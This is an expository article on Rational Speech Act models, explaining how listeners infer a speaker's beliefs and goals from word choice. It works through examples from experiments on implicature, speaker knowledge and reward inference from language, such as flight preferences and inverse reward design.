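# Treating utterances as rational actions to infer a speaker's beliefs and goals

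## How a listener can treat speech as a choice

Rational speech act (RSA) models are mathematical models of how people understand what others say. They belong to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context shapes what a speaker means. The models treat a sentence as an action that a speaker chooses from several alternatives for its effect on a listener. The listener then infers what would have made that choice sensible. Linguists and cognitive scientists built the models to explain everyday inferences, such as why "some of the cookies" usually suggests "not all of them". Because a speaker's choice of words also depends on their beliefs and goals, a listener might be able to infer those in the same way.

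Suppose a person walks into a kitchen with two cupboards, one containing tea and the other coffee, and opens the left one. They may want tea and believe the tea is there, or want coffee and believe the coffee is there. Before the person acts, an onlooker considers four combinations equally likely: the person wants tea or coffee, and believes the tea is on the left or the right. Opening the left cupboard eliminates two of these and leaves the other two equally likely. The person is still as likely to want tea as coffee, and as likely to believe the tea is on the left as on the right, so the onlooker has learned only how the desire and the belief fit together.

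Then the person says, "I'm getting the tea."

The person now seems to want tea rather than coffee, and since they went to the left cupboard, they must think the tea is in it. But the four words establish this desire and belief only if the person is telling the truth, means by "tea" what the onlooker means by it, and wants the onlooker to know what is going on. If someone after the last of the good coffee would have been just as likely to say the same thing, the sentence adds nothing. So we need to work out how much the sentence adds to what the listener can infer from the action, and what the listener has to assume before it adds anything.

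### Learning from what people do

In this literature, a *belief* is what an agent takes to be true, and modellers usually write it as a probability for each state of the world. A *goal* or *desire* is what the agent wants, and a *reward function* represents this by assigning a number to each outcome. Opening the cupboard is a *demonstration*, which is non-verbal behaviour from which an observer tries to learn what the agent wants.

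The standard formal method for learning from demonstrations is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour by trial and error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it alongside dynamic discrete choice, an older method economists use to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Both methods assume that people act to maximise expected reward, given what they believe their actions will lead to. Both also face a general form of the cupboard problem, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

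For some purposes this hardly matters. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate what travellers care about in a route, and it improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A system that only has to recommend roads people like can use any reward function that reproduces their choices, but someone who wants to know what a particular person wants needs the right one.

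A quantity meets that stronger demand, and is called *identified*, when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer. Rawat and Rust describe an example from a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who pays for the next episode may expect to enjoy it, or may be putting up with a dull episode for the sake of what comes later. The purchase looks the same either way. Lee and colleagues separated the two motives by assuming that a reader who quits gets a payoff of exactly zero from then on, which gave them a fixed point for measuring the other payoffs. The assumption is reasonable, but the separation depends on it. More generally, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), citing a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, notes that an observer cannot determine an agent's rewards from behaviour without assuming how the agent gets from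 wants to actions.

### Grice's cooperative speaker

A listener can treat speech as a choice by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, an idea that comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) wanted to treat talking as a variety of "purposive, indeed rational, behavior". He proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to follow a *cooperative principle*, which is roughly to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. The principle covers a set of maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

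A driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The sentence leaves open whether the garage has petrol to sell. But the remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might have some, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks this. Grice called a conclusion of this kind an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words. In general, the listener observes that the speaker said *p* and has no reason to think the speaker is not cooperating. Since a cooperative speaker would not have said *p* without also thinking *q*, the listener infers that the speaker believes *q*.

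A listener can infer ignorance in the same way. Two people are planning a holiday, one asks where a friend lives, and the other says "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is vaguer than the question required, probably because the speaker doesn't know the town. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader infers that the teacher believes the student is no good at philosophy and prefers not to put this in writing.

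Cooperation in Grice's sense doesn't require friendliness. Two people mending a car together may each plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded, but the principle applies as long as they share the immediate aim of getting it to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) reduces the requirement to two conditions, that the parties share a goal in communicating and that they know they share it. Grice knew that either can fail. A speaker can openly refuse to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"), which at least warns the listener, or quietly break a maxim, which misleads a listener who reasons in the usual way. Grice thought it would take real effort for people to drop the habit of cooperating, but he was unsure whether anyone could show that cooperating is rational and not merely customary. He also conceded that he had written the maxims as if the purpose of talk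 were the efficient exchange of information, when people also talk to influence and direct one another.

### From maxims to a calculation

The maxims predict that "some" will suggest "not all", but not how strongly. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, count this among the weaknesses of informal theories, since experiments on interpretation typically yield graded numbers and these theories predict only the direction of an inference. Their 2012 model replaces the list of maxims with a speaker who maximises a utility.

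Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, used a game with three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one of them in mind and may use one word to identify it. If the speaker says "blue", both blue objects fit, but someone who meant the circle could have said "circle" and left no doubt, so "blue" points towards the square. The paper used a mathematical version of this reasoning to make predictions, then compared them with the bets of 745 people recruited online. One group bet on which word a speaker would choose for a given object. Another guessed the object after the speaker used a word unfamiliar to the guessers, which measured how much each object stood out on its own. A third group heard a word they knew and bet on the object.

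The model predicted these last bets by combining the measured prominence of the objects with the assumed behaviour of the speaker. Its predictions correlated with the listeners' average bets at 0.99. When the researchers removed the easy cases, in which the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation was still 0.87. Prominence alone did not predict the bets. These results strongly support the arithmetic in a setting with three objects, a handful of words and no reason for anyone to mislead.

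The approach is now applied to much more than coloured shapes. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the most prominent formal account in probabilistic pragmatics, and describes its listener as reasoning about the speaker's hidden beliefs, communicative goals and alternative utterances. The basic version has three layers, and its listener infers only a state of the world.

At the bottom is the *literal listener*, an imaginary hearer who takes words at their dictionary meaning. Write $s$ for a possible state of the world, $u$ for an utterance, and $T(u,s)$ for a function that equals 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The literal listener starts from prior probabilities $P(s)$, strikes out every state in which the utterance is false, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

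$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto T(u,s)\,P(s)$$

The literal listener stops an infinite regress of speakers thinking about listeners thinking about speakers, and brings the ordinary meanings of words into the model. Nobody has to assume that such listeners exist.

The *pragmatic speaker* chooses an utterance by its expected effect on the literal listener. The *speaker utility*, the quantity the speaker is assumed to maximise, is how much probability the listener will put on the true state, on a logarithmic scale, minus the cost $C(u)$ of producing the utterance:

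$$U(u,s) = \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, U(u,s)\big)$$

The second formula is a *softmax*, which makes better utterances more likely without making the best one certain. The *rationality parameter* $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the utterance with the highest utility. When $\alpha$ is very large, the speaker almost always picks it, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the speaker chooses almost at random among the true utterances.

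The *pragmatic listener* then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The evidence here is the fact that the speaker chose this utterance:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

These formulas closely resemble the models of action. According to Rawat and Rust, economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same softmax rule for people choosing cars or routes, using the long-run value of an action where RSA uses the utility of an utterance. They interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' version, the person chooses optimally, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, while an early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the randomness as error. The $\alpha$ in an RSA model is ambiguous in the same way. A low value may describe a careless speaker, or a careful one with motives that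 the modeller left out.

The speaker rule also excludes false utterances. If an utterance is false in the speaker's state, the literal listener gives that state probability zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker has no chance of choosing the utterance. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, make this explicit by splitting the speaker rule into truth, informativeness and economy, which match Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The parameter $\alpha$ affects only informativeness and economy, so lowering it makes the speaker vaguer or more long-winded but never makes the speaker say something false. The basic model also assumes that the speaker knows the true state, so the speaker's beliefs about it are always correct.

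### Four cookies

*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) works through an example small enough to check by hand. There are four cookies, and Alex ate between zero and four of them. Each of these five states has a prior probability of 0.2. The speaker knows how many Alex ate and can say that Alex ate "all", "some" or "none" of the cookies. "Some" literally means at least one, so it is true even if Alex ate all four. The utterance cost is zero, and $\alpha$ is 1.

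With these settings the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the true state after hearing it. Suppose Alex ate all four cookies. The literal listener would assign that state a probability of 1 after hearing "all", but only 0.25 after hearing "some", which is true of four states the listener considers equally likely. The speaker is therefore four times as likely to say "all" as "some", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three cookies, "some" is the only true option and the speaker always uses it.

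Now the listener hears "some".

| Cookies Alex ate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Literal listener after "some" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the speaker says "some" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prior times that chance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Pragmatic listener after "some" | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

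The fourth row adds up to 0.64, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last row. The probability that Alex ate everything is 0.25 for the literal listener and 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06, for the pragmatic one. It is lower for the pragmatic listener only because the speaker could have used another sentence and didn't.

Linguists traditionally read Grice as saying that an implicature is either present or absent, but in this calculation its strength depends on the situation. With ten cookies instead of four, "some" is a much poorer way of saying that Alex ate them all, and the probability that Alex did so falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Degen points out that the theory predicts a stronger "not all" for larger sets, and that as far as she knew nobody had tested this in detail.

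### What the modeller has to supply

The modeller chose all the numbers that went into the table, and the conclusion depends on them. With the original inputs, a listener who hears "some" assigns a probability of 0.06 to Alex having eaten all four cookies. The next table shows that probability recalculated after changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their original values.

| Input | Original setting | Changed setting | New answer |
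|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative utterances | "all", "some", "none" | add "one", "two" and "three", meaning exactly that many | 0.25 |
| Meanings | "some" is true of one to four cookies | "some" is true of one to three only | 0 |
| Prior | 0.2 for every state | 0.9 for all four eaten, 0.025 for each other state | 0.85 |
| Speaker utility | inform the listener, at no cost | the same, but saying "all" costs 1.39 | 0.14 |
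| Rationality parameter | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 4$ | 0.001 |

The top row is perhaps the most surprising. If the speaker could have given an exact number, "some" is an odd thing to say whether Alex ate two cookies or four, so the inference to "not all" disappears. Degen stresses that RSA does not specify which alternatives count, so the modeller has to decide that separately. She also cites evidence that the available alternatives affect real listeners. In experiments, people found "some" a less natural description of small sets when number words were available.

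If the cost of "all" stays at zero and $\alpha$ approaches zero instead, the answer is again 0.14, as in the cost row. A listener responds to "some" in the same way whether they assume the speaker finds "all" troublesome or scarcely cares about being informative, so an analyst who saw only that response could not tell which assumption the listener had made. The cupboard example has the same ambiguity, with different unknowns.

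Frank and Goodman measured one input to their model, the prior, with a separate group of participants. The game fixed the words and objects, and they stipulated the rest. The derivation in their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) sets $\alpha$ to 1, gives all words the same cost, and has speaker and listener share a vocabulary and a view of the objects. These stipulations are mild in a laboratory game with coloured shapes, but even a well-measured prior can mislead outside such a game. Scontras and colleagues describe a study in which people read that someone threw fifteen marbles into a pool and that, according to a witness, "some of the marbles sank". Everyone knows that marbles sink, so a strong prior should have overwhelmed the implicature that some didn't, but readers still concluded that some had floated. The researchers could account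 for this only by letting the listener doubt the usual prior and suspect that something about the situation was strange.

The speaker utility is the most important of the five inputs for inferring what a person thinks, because it specifies what the speaker is trying to do. The speaker's goal might be to inform the listener, but Goodman and Frank also list others, including staying on topic and being kind. A speaker with a private interest in what the listener comes to believe would need yet another utility. The listener will interpret the same words differently depending on which goal the model gives the speaker. Goodman and Frank also stress that "rational" describes what listeners assume about speakers, and that how rational speakers actually are is a separate question. A listener who reasons correctly from that assumption can therefore still be wrong about the speaker.

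In the kitchen example, the basic model can interpret "I'm getting the tea" by treating what the person is fetching as the state and "I'm getting the coffee" as the alternative utterance. Each sentence is true in only one state, and the modelled speaker never says anything false, so the listener becomes certain that the person is fetching tea. If the person has also opened the left-hand door, the listener can infer that they believe the tea is in that cupboard. The listener's certainty depends on the assumption, built into the speaker's utility, that the speaker never lies.

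Researchers and philosophers can draw different conclusions from that result. One view is that speech reveals both belief and desire, because people choose sentences to make their minds known, and a listener with a good enough model of how they choose can infer the two together. Another is that language merely replaces uncertainty about what a person believes and wants with uncertainty about what they intend by speaking and whether they are honest. A third is that speech and action must be interpreted together, because a listener can check what people say against what they do and use what they say to explain their actions.

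## Inferring what a speaker believes

The claim that speech reveals beliefs is easier to defend than the claim that it reveals desires. When someone says that a restaurant "might" be open, the listener learns something about the restaurant, and also that the speaker hasn't checked. The basic RSA model can't produce the second inference, because its speaker always knows the true state. Scontras and colleagues describe a speaker who sees an empty plate with crumbs on it and says "John ate some of the pizza." John may have eaten the whole pizza, but a speaker who hasn't looked in the box can't safely say so. A listener who knows this shouldn't conclude that there is any pizza left.

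### A speaker who has seen only part of the world

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the model to speakers of this kind. Their speaker looks at $a$ objects out of a larger set and finds that $o$ of them have some property. This gives the speaker a belief about the whole set, $P(s \mid o,a)$, and the speaker then chooses words by how informative they can expect them to be if that belief is right. Leaving out the cost of utterances, the speaker rule becomes:

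$$P_{S_1}(u \mid o,a) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_s P(s \mid o,a)\,\ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u)\Big)$$

The listener knows how many objects the speaker looked at but not what the speaker found. So the listener goes through every observation the speaker might have made, and adds up the chances that each one occurred and led to the utterance:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u,a) \propto P(s)\sum_o P_{S_1}(u \mid o,a)\,P(o \mid a,s)$$

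Suppose Laura has received three letters, and the listener thinks they are equally likely to contain zero, one, two or three cheques. Laura can say that "all", "some" or "none" of the letters contain cheques, and $\alpha$ is 1. If she has opened all three letters, the calculation works as it did for the cookies. If she had found three cheques, she would say "all" with probability 3/4, so a listener who hears "some" infers that three cheques are unlikely.

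Now suppose she has opened only two letters and found a cheque in each. The third may be empty, so "all" might be false, and the logarithm in the speaker rule excludes "all" just as it excluded false utterances in the basic model. She therefore says "some", as she also does if she found only one cheque. If she found none, she can't be sure that any word is true, and in this example she says nothing.

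The listener then works out how likely Laura was to say "some" in each state. If there are two or three cheques, she was certain to find at least one and say "some". If there is only one, she had a two-thirds chance of opening the letter that contained it. Rescaling these chances gives the middle row of the table, and the same steps give the other rows.

| Letters Laura opened | No cheques | One | Two | Three |
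|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Two | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| One | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The inference to "not all" disappears if Laura has left a letter unopened. If she has opened just one, it is most likely that all three letters contain cheques, because a single letter is most likely to contain a cheque when they all do.

### Betting on Laura's letters

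Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested these predictions on fifty people, using short stories about three objects. In one story, letters to Laura's company "almost always" have cheques inside. The researchers set this high expectation so that a low later bet on three cheques was unlikely to mean that participants had never expected three. Participants first divided $100 among the possible numbers of cheques, from zero to three. Laura then told them on the phone how many letters she had looked at and that some had cheques inside. They divided another $100 among the same numbers, and finally bet on whether Laura knew the exact number.

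When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared, and participants bet more on three cheques than when she had looked at all three letters.

Some participants doubted that Laura's knowledge was as limited as her words implied, perhaps because she could have found out in some other way. Even when she had opened only two letters, they bet $35 on average that she knew the exact number. Goodman and Stuhlmüller therefore excluded from these results every trial in which a participant bet less than $70 on the expected answer about her knowledge. Their test statistics imply that they kept 44 of 50 trials when Laura had opened all the letters, 32 when she had opened one, and 29 when she had opened two.

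A second experiment, with another fifty people, replaced "some" with number words. In the model, "one" means at least one and "two" means at least two, and the exact meanings are implicatures. In one case, Laura has opened two of the three letters and says that one has a cheque inside. If both had contained cheques, she would have said "two", so one of them was probably empty and there are probably not three cheques. The unopened letter may still contain one, so the model predicts that the total could be one or two. As predicted, participants bet more on one cheque than on three, but no more on one than on two. When Laura had found a cheque in every letter she opened but hadn't opened them all, participants did not infer from her number word that there were no more. A rule that removed implicatures whenever the speaker lacked full knowledge would not predict the partial inference participants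 made when one of the two opened letters was empty.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller excluded a larger share of trials in this second experiment, about half of those in which Laura had partial knowledge. To include all the trials, they added to the model each participant's own estimate of the chance that Laura knew everything. The model's predictions then correlated with the average bets at 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the selected trials. So the exclusions probably didn't create the pattern, although in both cases they had fitted the model's parameters to the bets it was predicting. The median correlation for individual participants was 0.75.

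The more important limit for inferring beliefs is that participants didn't have to work out from Laura's words how many letters she had looked at. She announced the number, and the model treats it as something both parties know. Participants only had to use it to interpret the rest of what she said.

Zhang, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives*, repeated the test in four preregistered experiments, three with 240 participants and one with 390. Again the speaker said how much she had seen, and this time the question also included an instruction to assume that she was describing her knowledge accurately. The effect appeared in all four experiments. After hearing "some", participants put the chance that not all the objects had the property at 61 to 64 per cent when the speaker had seen all of them, and at 43 to 49 per cent when she had seen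 two out of three.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the speakers in surrounding stories used number words. If Laura could have said "two", her choice of "some" suggests that she found only one cheque. In the worked example, adding "one", "two" and "three" in their "at least" senses lowers the probability of three cheques from 0.375 to 0.27 when she has opened two letters, and hardly changes it when she has opened all three. Two of the four experiments found the predicted pattern. In the first experiment, the effect fell short of statistical significance. In the third, where the surrounding stories used only the numbers one to five, number words strengthened the "not all" inference regardless of what the speaker had seen, which the model doesn't predict. A listener's conclusions about Laura's evidence therefore depend partly on which words the listener thinks she normally uses, and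 the evidence on how people pick up those habits is mixed.

### Working out how much the speaker knows

The same model can treat the speaker's access as another unknown. The listener gives each possible amount of access a prior probability $P(a)$ and infers the state, the observation and the access together:

$$P_{L_1}(s,o,a \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid o,a)\,P(o \mid a,s)\,P(a)\,P(s)$$

How much a listener can learn about how many letters Laura has opened depends heavily on the word she uses. Suppose the listener thinks she is equally likely to have opened one, two or three. If she says "all", she must have opened all three, because otherwise an unopened letter could have been empty. If she says "some", the three possibilities remain close to even, with probabilities between 0.29 and 0.39.

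The speaker rule above can't handle probability words, which ought to be better evidence because people use them to talk about uncertainty. Herbstritt and Franke (2018), in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, point out that the rule's speaker never says anything that might be false. Suppose the speaker has drawn three red balls and one blue from an urn of ten red and blue balls. Most of the balls could still be blue, so this speaker would never say that the next ball will "probably" be red, although real people do. Herbstritt and Franke replaced the logarithmic score with a measure of the distance between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's that always stays finite, so their speaker can sincerely say something that turns out to be wrong. Scontras and colleagues conclude from Goodman and Stuhlmüller's published plots that Goodman and Stuhlmüller had also run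 a less strict version than the formula they printed. In that version, the speaker picks one state they consider possible and describes it.

Herbstritt and Franke first asked 89 people to play a sender who draws some balls from such an urn and then tells a partner how likely the next ball is to be red. Senders who had seen six red balls out of eight mostly said "probably". Those who had seen three out of four, the same proportion from a smaller sample, split almost evenly between "probably" and "possibly". So the choice of word carried information about how much evidence the sender had, as well as whether that evidence favored red.

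Another 145 people played the partner. After reading a message, they guessed the contents of the urn, how many balls the sender had drawn, and how many of those were red. This time nobody told them the sender's access, and their guesses about it correlated with the fitted model's predictions at about 0.80. In a further experiment with two-part hedges, listeners guessed on average that a sender who called red "certainly likely" had drawn 6.5 balls, compared with 6.2 for "likely" and 5.5 for "might be likely". The ordering is sensible, but the averages differ by only about one ball out of ten. Listeners could tell roughly who was better informed, but they could infer little from the words about exactly how much anyone had seen.

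Hedges can also help people coordinate. *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (Sbardolini, 2021) describes two friends who want to spend the weekend together, at the beach if it is sunny and in a café if it rains. One thinks it will rain but isn't confident, and expects the other to disagree. If she says "It might be raining", her friend learns that she leans towards rain but is unsure, and the café becomes a natural suggestion. Sbardolini argues mathematically that ideal reasoners could benefit from such sentences. The argument requires that each friend gains only if the other does, so that neither has a reason to deceive.

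*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) argues that a vague word can tell a listener more about a speaker's belief than a precise one. In its example, a speaker who has been to a party is certain that there were between 40 and 100 guests, thinks 70 the most likely number, and sees an 80 per cent chance of between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out most of what the speaker thinks. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but has a one-in-five chance of being false. "Around 70" rules out neither 55 nor 85, yet it suggests that numbers near 70 are more likely than numbers further away. This is because "around 70" could cover a narrow or a wide range, and 70 falls inside all of them while 85 falls inside only the wide ones. A listener can therefore infer something about the shape of the speaker's uncertainty as well as its limits. The argument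 rests on a model and on intuitions about examples like this one, and it assumes that the speaker is cooperative.

### What a description gives away

People also reveal what they know when they aren't talking about knowledge or uncertainty. If there are two cups in the kitchen and a friend asks for "the cup", the friend has probably noticed only one of them. In *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021) tested how precisely listeners draw such conclusions.

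Sixty participants looked at pairs of displays, each with four coloured shapes in the corners of a grid. A speaker described one shape in each display, but had a blind spot in the same corner of both and didn't know it. Participants had to work out which shapes the speaker meant and where the blind spot was. If the speaker says "the triangle" when there are two triangles, one of them is probably in the blind spot. If the speaker says "the blue triangle", the speaker can probably see both. The second inference is weaker, because people often mention colours when they don't need to.

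The model infers the intended object $t$ and the speaker's belief $b$ about which objects are there at the same time:

$$P(t,b \mid u) \propto \sum_r P(u \mid t,b,r)\,P(r)\,P(t \mid b)\,P(b)$$

Here $r$ is the speaker's tendency to add unnecessary adjectives. Otherwise, the speaker uses the shortest description that distinguishes the object from the others they can see, with a small chance of saying too little. The listener doesn't know $r$ in advance and averages over its possible values.

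The model's predictions of the blind spot's location correlated with the participants' average judgements at 0.95. A simpler model, which assumed that people describe only what they can see but did not use their choice of adjectives, reached 0.56. Both models reached 0.99 for identifying the shapes, since most of the descriptions fitted only one shape. So the adjectives mattered mainly for working out what the speaker knew. Individual judgements were noisier, with average correlations of 0.59 for the full model and 0.35 for the simpler one. A third experiment, with 200 people and pictures of real objects, gave similar results for colours, sizes and the choice between more and less specific nouns.

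The second experiment tested whether listeners adjust to a speaker's habits. Participants first saw a speaker describe several shapes, using zero to three unnecessary size adjectives. The speaker then used a size adjective that would be needed only if the speaker could see a particular corner. Participants who had heard a concise speaker took the adjective as a sign that the speaker could see that corner, while those who had heard a wordy speaker learned almost nothing from it.

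In these experiments listeners inferred a belief that nobody had stated, which is a stronger result than the bets on Laura's letters. But the researchers told participants that the speaker was missing exactly one of four objects, so in the first two experiments participants were choosing among four possible beliefs. The researchers also asked about the blind spot directly and set no time limit. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez note that listeners often do worse at the reverse task. When someone who can't see the smallest of three balls asks for "the small ball", listeners who know this still tend to look first at the smallest one, and sometimes reach for it.

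### When the speaker may not want to inform

Suppose Laura has opened all three letters, found three cheques, and wants to keep one for herself. She can say "some of the letters have cheques inside" without lying. If the listener knows that she would do this, one, two and three cheques are equally likely after she says "some", so the probability of three cheques is 0.33, compared with 0.11 if the listener assumes she is being helpful. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that she is being helpful, the probability is 0.24. The inference from "some" to "not all" therefore depends on the speaker being willing to say "all" when it is true, which an honest speaker may not be.

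A listener can infer from "might" that the speaker has limited evidence only if a better-informed speaker would have said something stronger. Most inferences from hedges share this weakness, since a speaker who is certain may still hedge to avoid blame. Herbstritt and Franke avoided the problem by telling participants that the two players were cooperating to guess what was in the urn. Some inferences need weaker assumptions about the speaker. If Laura never asserts anything she can't vouch for, the listener can infer from "all" that she has opened every letter, even if she has no interest in being helpful. Inferring a blind spot from a description requires only that the speaker wants the listener to pick out the right object. Even a guest who plans to steal from the host wants to be handed the right cup, so "the cup" is good evidence that the guest has seen only one, unless they have some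 reason to seem less observant than they are.

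## Inferring what a speaker wants

When a guest asks for "the cup", the host knows what the guest wants but hasn't been told why. The host needs to know the reason to have the right things on the table next time. The claim that speech reveals desires requires evidence that listeners can infer such reasons, including ones the speaker did not intend to state.

### The JetBlue flight

A traveller tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive one available. The agent can book it now, but would also like to pick a good flight next month, when the options will be different, without asking again. The choice alone doesn't show whether the traveller likes JetBlue or expensive flights. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) points out that the wording helps, because the traveller could have said "the expensive flight"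 instead.

How much it helps depends on what the traveller was trying to do. Someone who only wants this flight booked can use any words that pick it out. Someone who expects the agent to book other flights later has a reason to mention what they care about. The speaker in Lin and colleagues' model is a mixture of the two:

$$P_S(u \mid \theta, O) = \nu\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, O) + (1-\nu)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

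Here $O$ is the set of flights on offer, and $\theta$ is a list of numbers for how much the traveller likes or dislikes each feature of a flight, such as its airline or price. In the first term, the speaker finds the flight whose features score highest in total under $\theta$ and chooses words that would lead a simple instruction-follower to it. In the second, the speaker ignores the available flights and describes $\theta$ itself. The weight $\nu$, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, measures how much the speaker cares about the present booking compared with later ones.

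The listener applies Bayes' rule as in the basic RSA model, but the unknown is now what the speaker wants:

$$P_L(\theta \mid u, O) \propto P_S(u \mid \theta, O)\,P(\theta)$$

After each booking, the result becomes the prior for the next one.

Suppose the traveller cares either only about flying JetBlue or only about flying expensively, and the agent considers these equally likely. The traveller can say "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight", both of which identify the same flight. A completely nearsighted speaker ($\nu = 1$) chooses between them at random, while a completely farsighted one ($\nu = 0$) always names the feature they care about. After the agent hears "JetBlue", the probability that the traveller cares about JetBlue is $1 - \nu/2$. This is 1 for the farsighted speaker and 0.5 for the nearsighted one, from whom the agent learns no more than it would from the chosen flight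 alone. Lin and colleagues assumed an even mixture ($\nu = 0.5$) in their tests, which gives 0.75. With a wider range of possible preferences, the agent should also stay unsure about price, since the traveller may prefer cheap flights and have paid extra for JetBlue.

### Booking flights for a stranger

Lin and colleagues tested the model on FlightPref, a game they built for pairs of people recruited online. One player was a customer with flight preferences, and the other was an assistant who had to learn them. In each round, both saw three new flights. The customer began by describing the best one in their own words, and in later rounds the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20, so customers benefited from revealing their preferences early. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games. Some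 customers said just enough to identify a flight, and others tried to list everything they liked. Many messages, such as "one stop that is short", did a little of both.

The researchers then gave the messages to several versions of the model and tested whether each version could use its estimate of $\theta$ to pick the customer's best flight from sets of three it had not seen.

| What the listener learns from | Correct picks from new flights |
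|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words refer to ($\nu = 1$) | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of preferences ($\nu = 0$) | 57.8% |
| Both ($\nu = 0.5$) | 59.1% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 12 per cent, from 52.8 to 59.1 per cent accuracy. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and a listener who knew three of the eight features perfectly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2 per cent. The 52.8 per cent baseline treated language as a way of pointing to actions, which made it a reasonable comparison in 2022 because earlier methods had mostly done the same. But the full model beat the version that treated words only as descriptions of preferences by just 1.3 points, so most of the improvement came from using what people said about their preferences.

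Reasoning about the speaker's choice of words did matter, since accuracy fell to about 53 per cent when Lin and colleagues removed that step and inferred preferences directly from the words. Words helped most in the early rounds, and choices helped more later. Customers kept mentioning the same few features that mattered most to them, whereas each new choice gave some information about all eight. A listener who knew whether to treat each message as pointing to a flight or describing a preference would have reached 62.9 per cent. Knowing how farsighted each remark is would therefore be useful, but a fixed $\nu$ can't capture this.

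These results come from favourable conditions. Lin and colleagues evaluated the model on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had understood each other best. They also gave the people playing customers random preferences, so nobody had to work out what they really liked. Both players saw every feature of every flight, so they couldn't disagree about what a flight was like. Outside the game, a traveller might ask for JetBlue because they wrongly believe it has the most legroom. An agent who concluded that the traveller liked JetBlue itself would keep booking it even when another airline had more legroom.

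### Instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

Engineers who want a machine to behave well have to write a reward function for it, and the function often describes what they want poorly. *Inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the written function as evidence of the engineer's aims. The machine infers what the engineer wanted by assuming that they expected this function to produce good behaviour. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins et al., 2022) applies the same idea to speech. In its model, a speaker chooses words that will lead the listener to act well, and the listener infers the rewards that would explain the choice.

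Their example is a guide who advises a tourist picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its value is the sum of the two. Green adds 2 and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red or solid mushrooms gain nothing from those features. The guide sees only the first patch, which contains three mushrooms, and the tourist may go on to others alone. The *speaker's horizon* $H$ is the number of patches the guide has in mind:

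$$U(u \mid \theta, O, H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(u \mid \theta, O) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}(u \mid \theta)$$

$O$ is now the patch in view and $\theta$ the values of the features. $U_{\text{now}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect in this patch after hearing the message, and $U_{\text{later}}$ is the average expected reward over all the patches they might visit afterwards.

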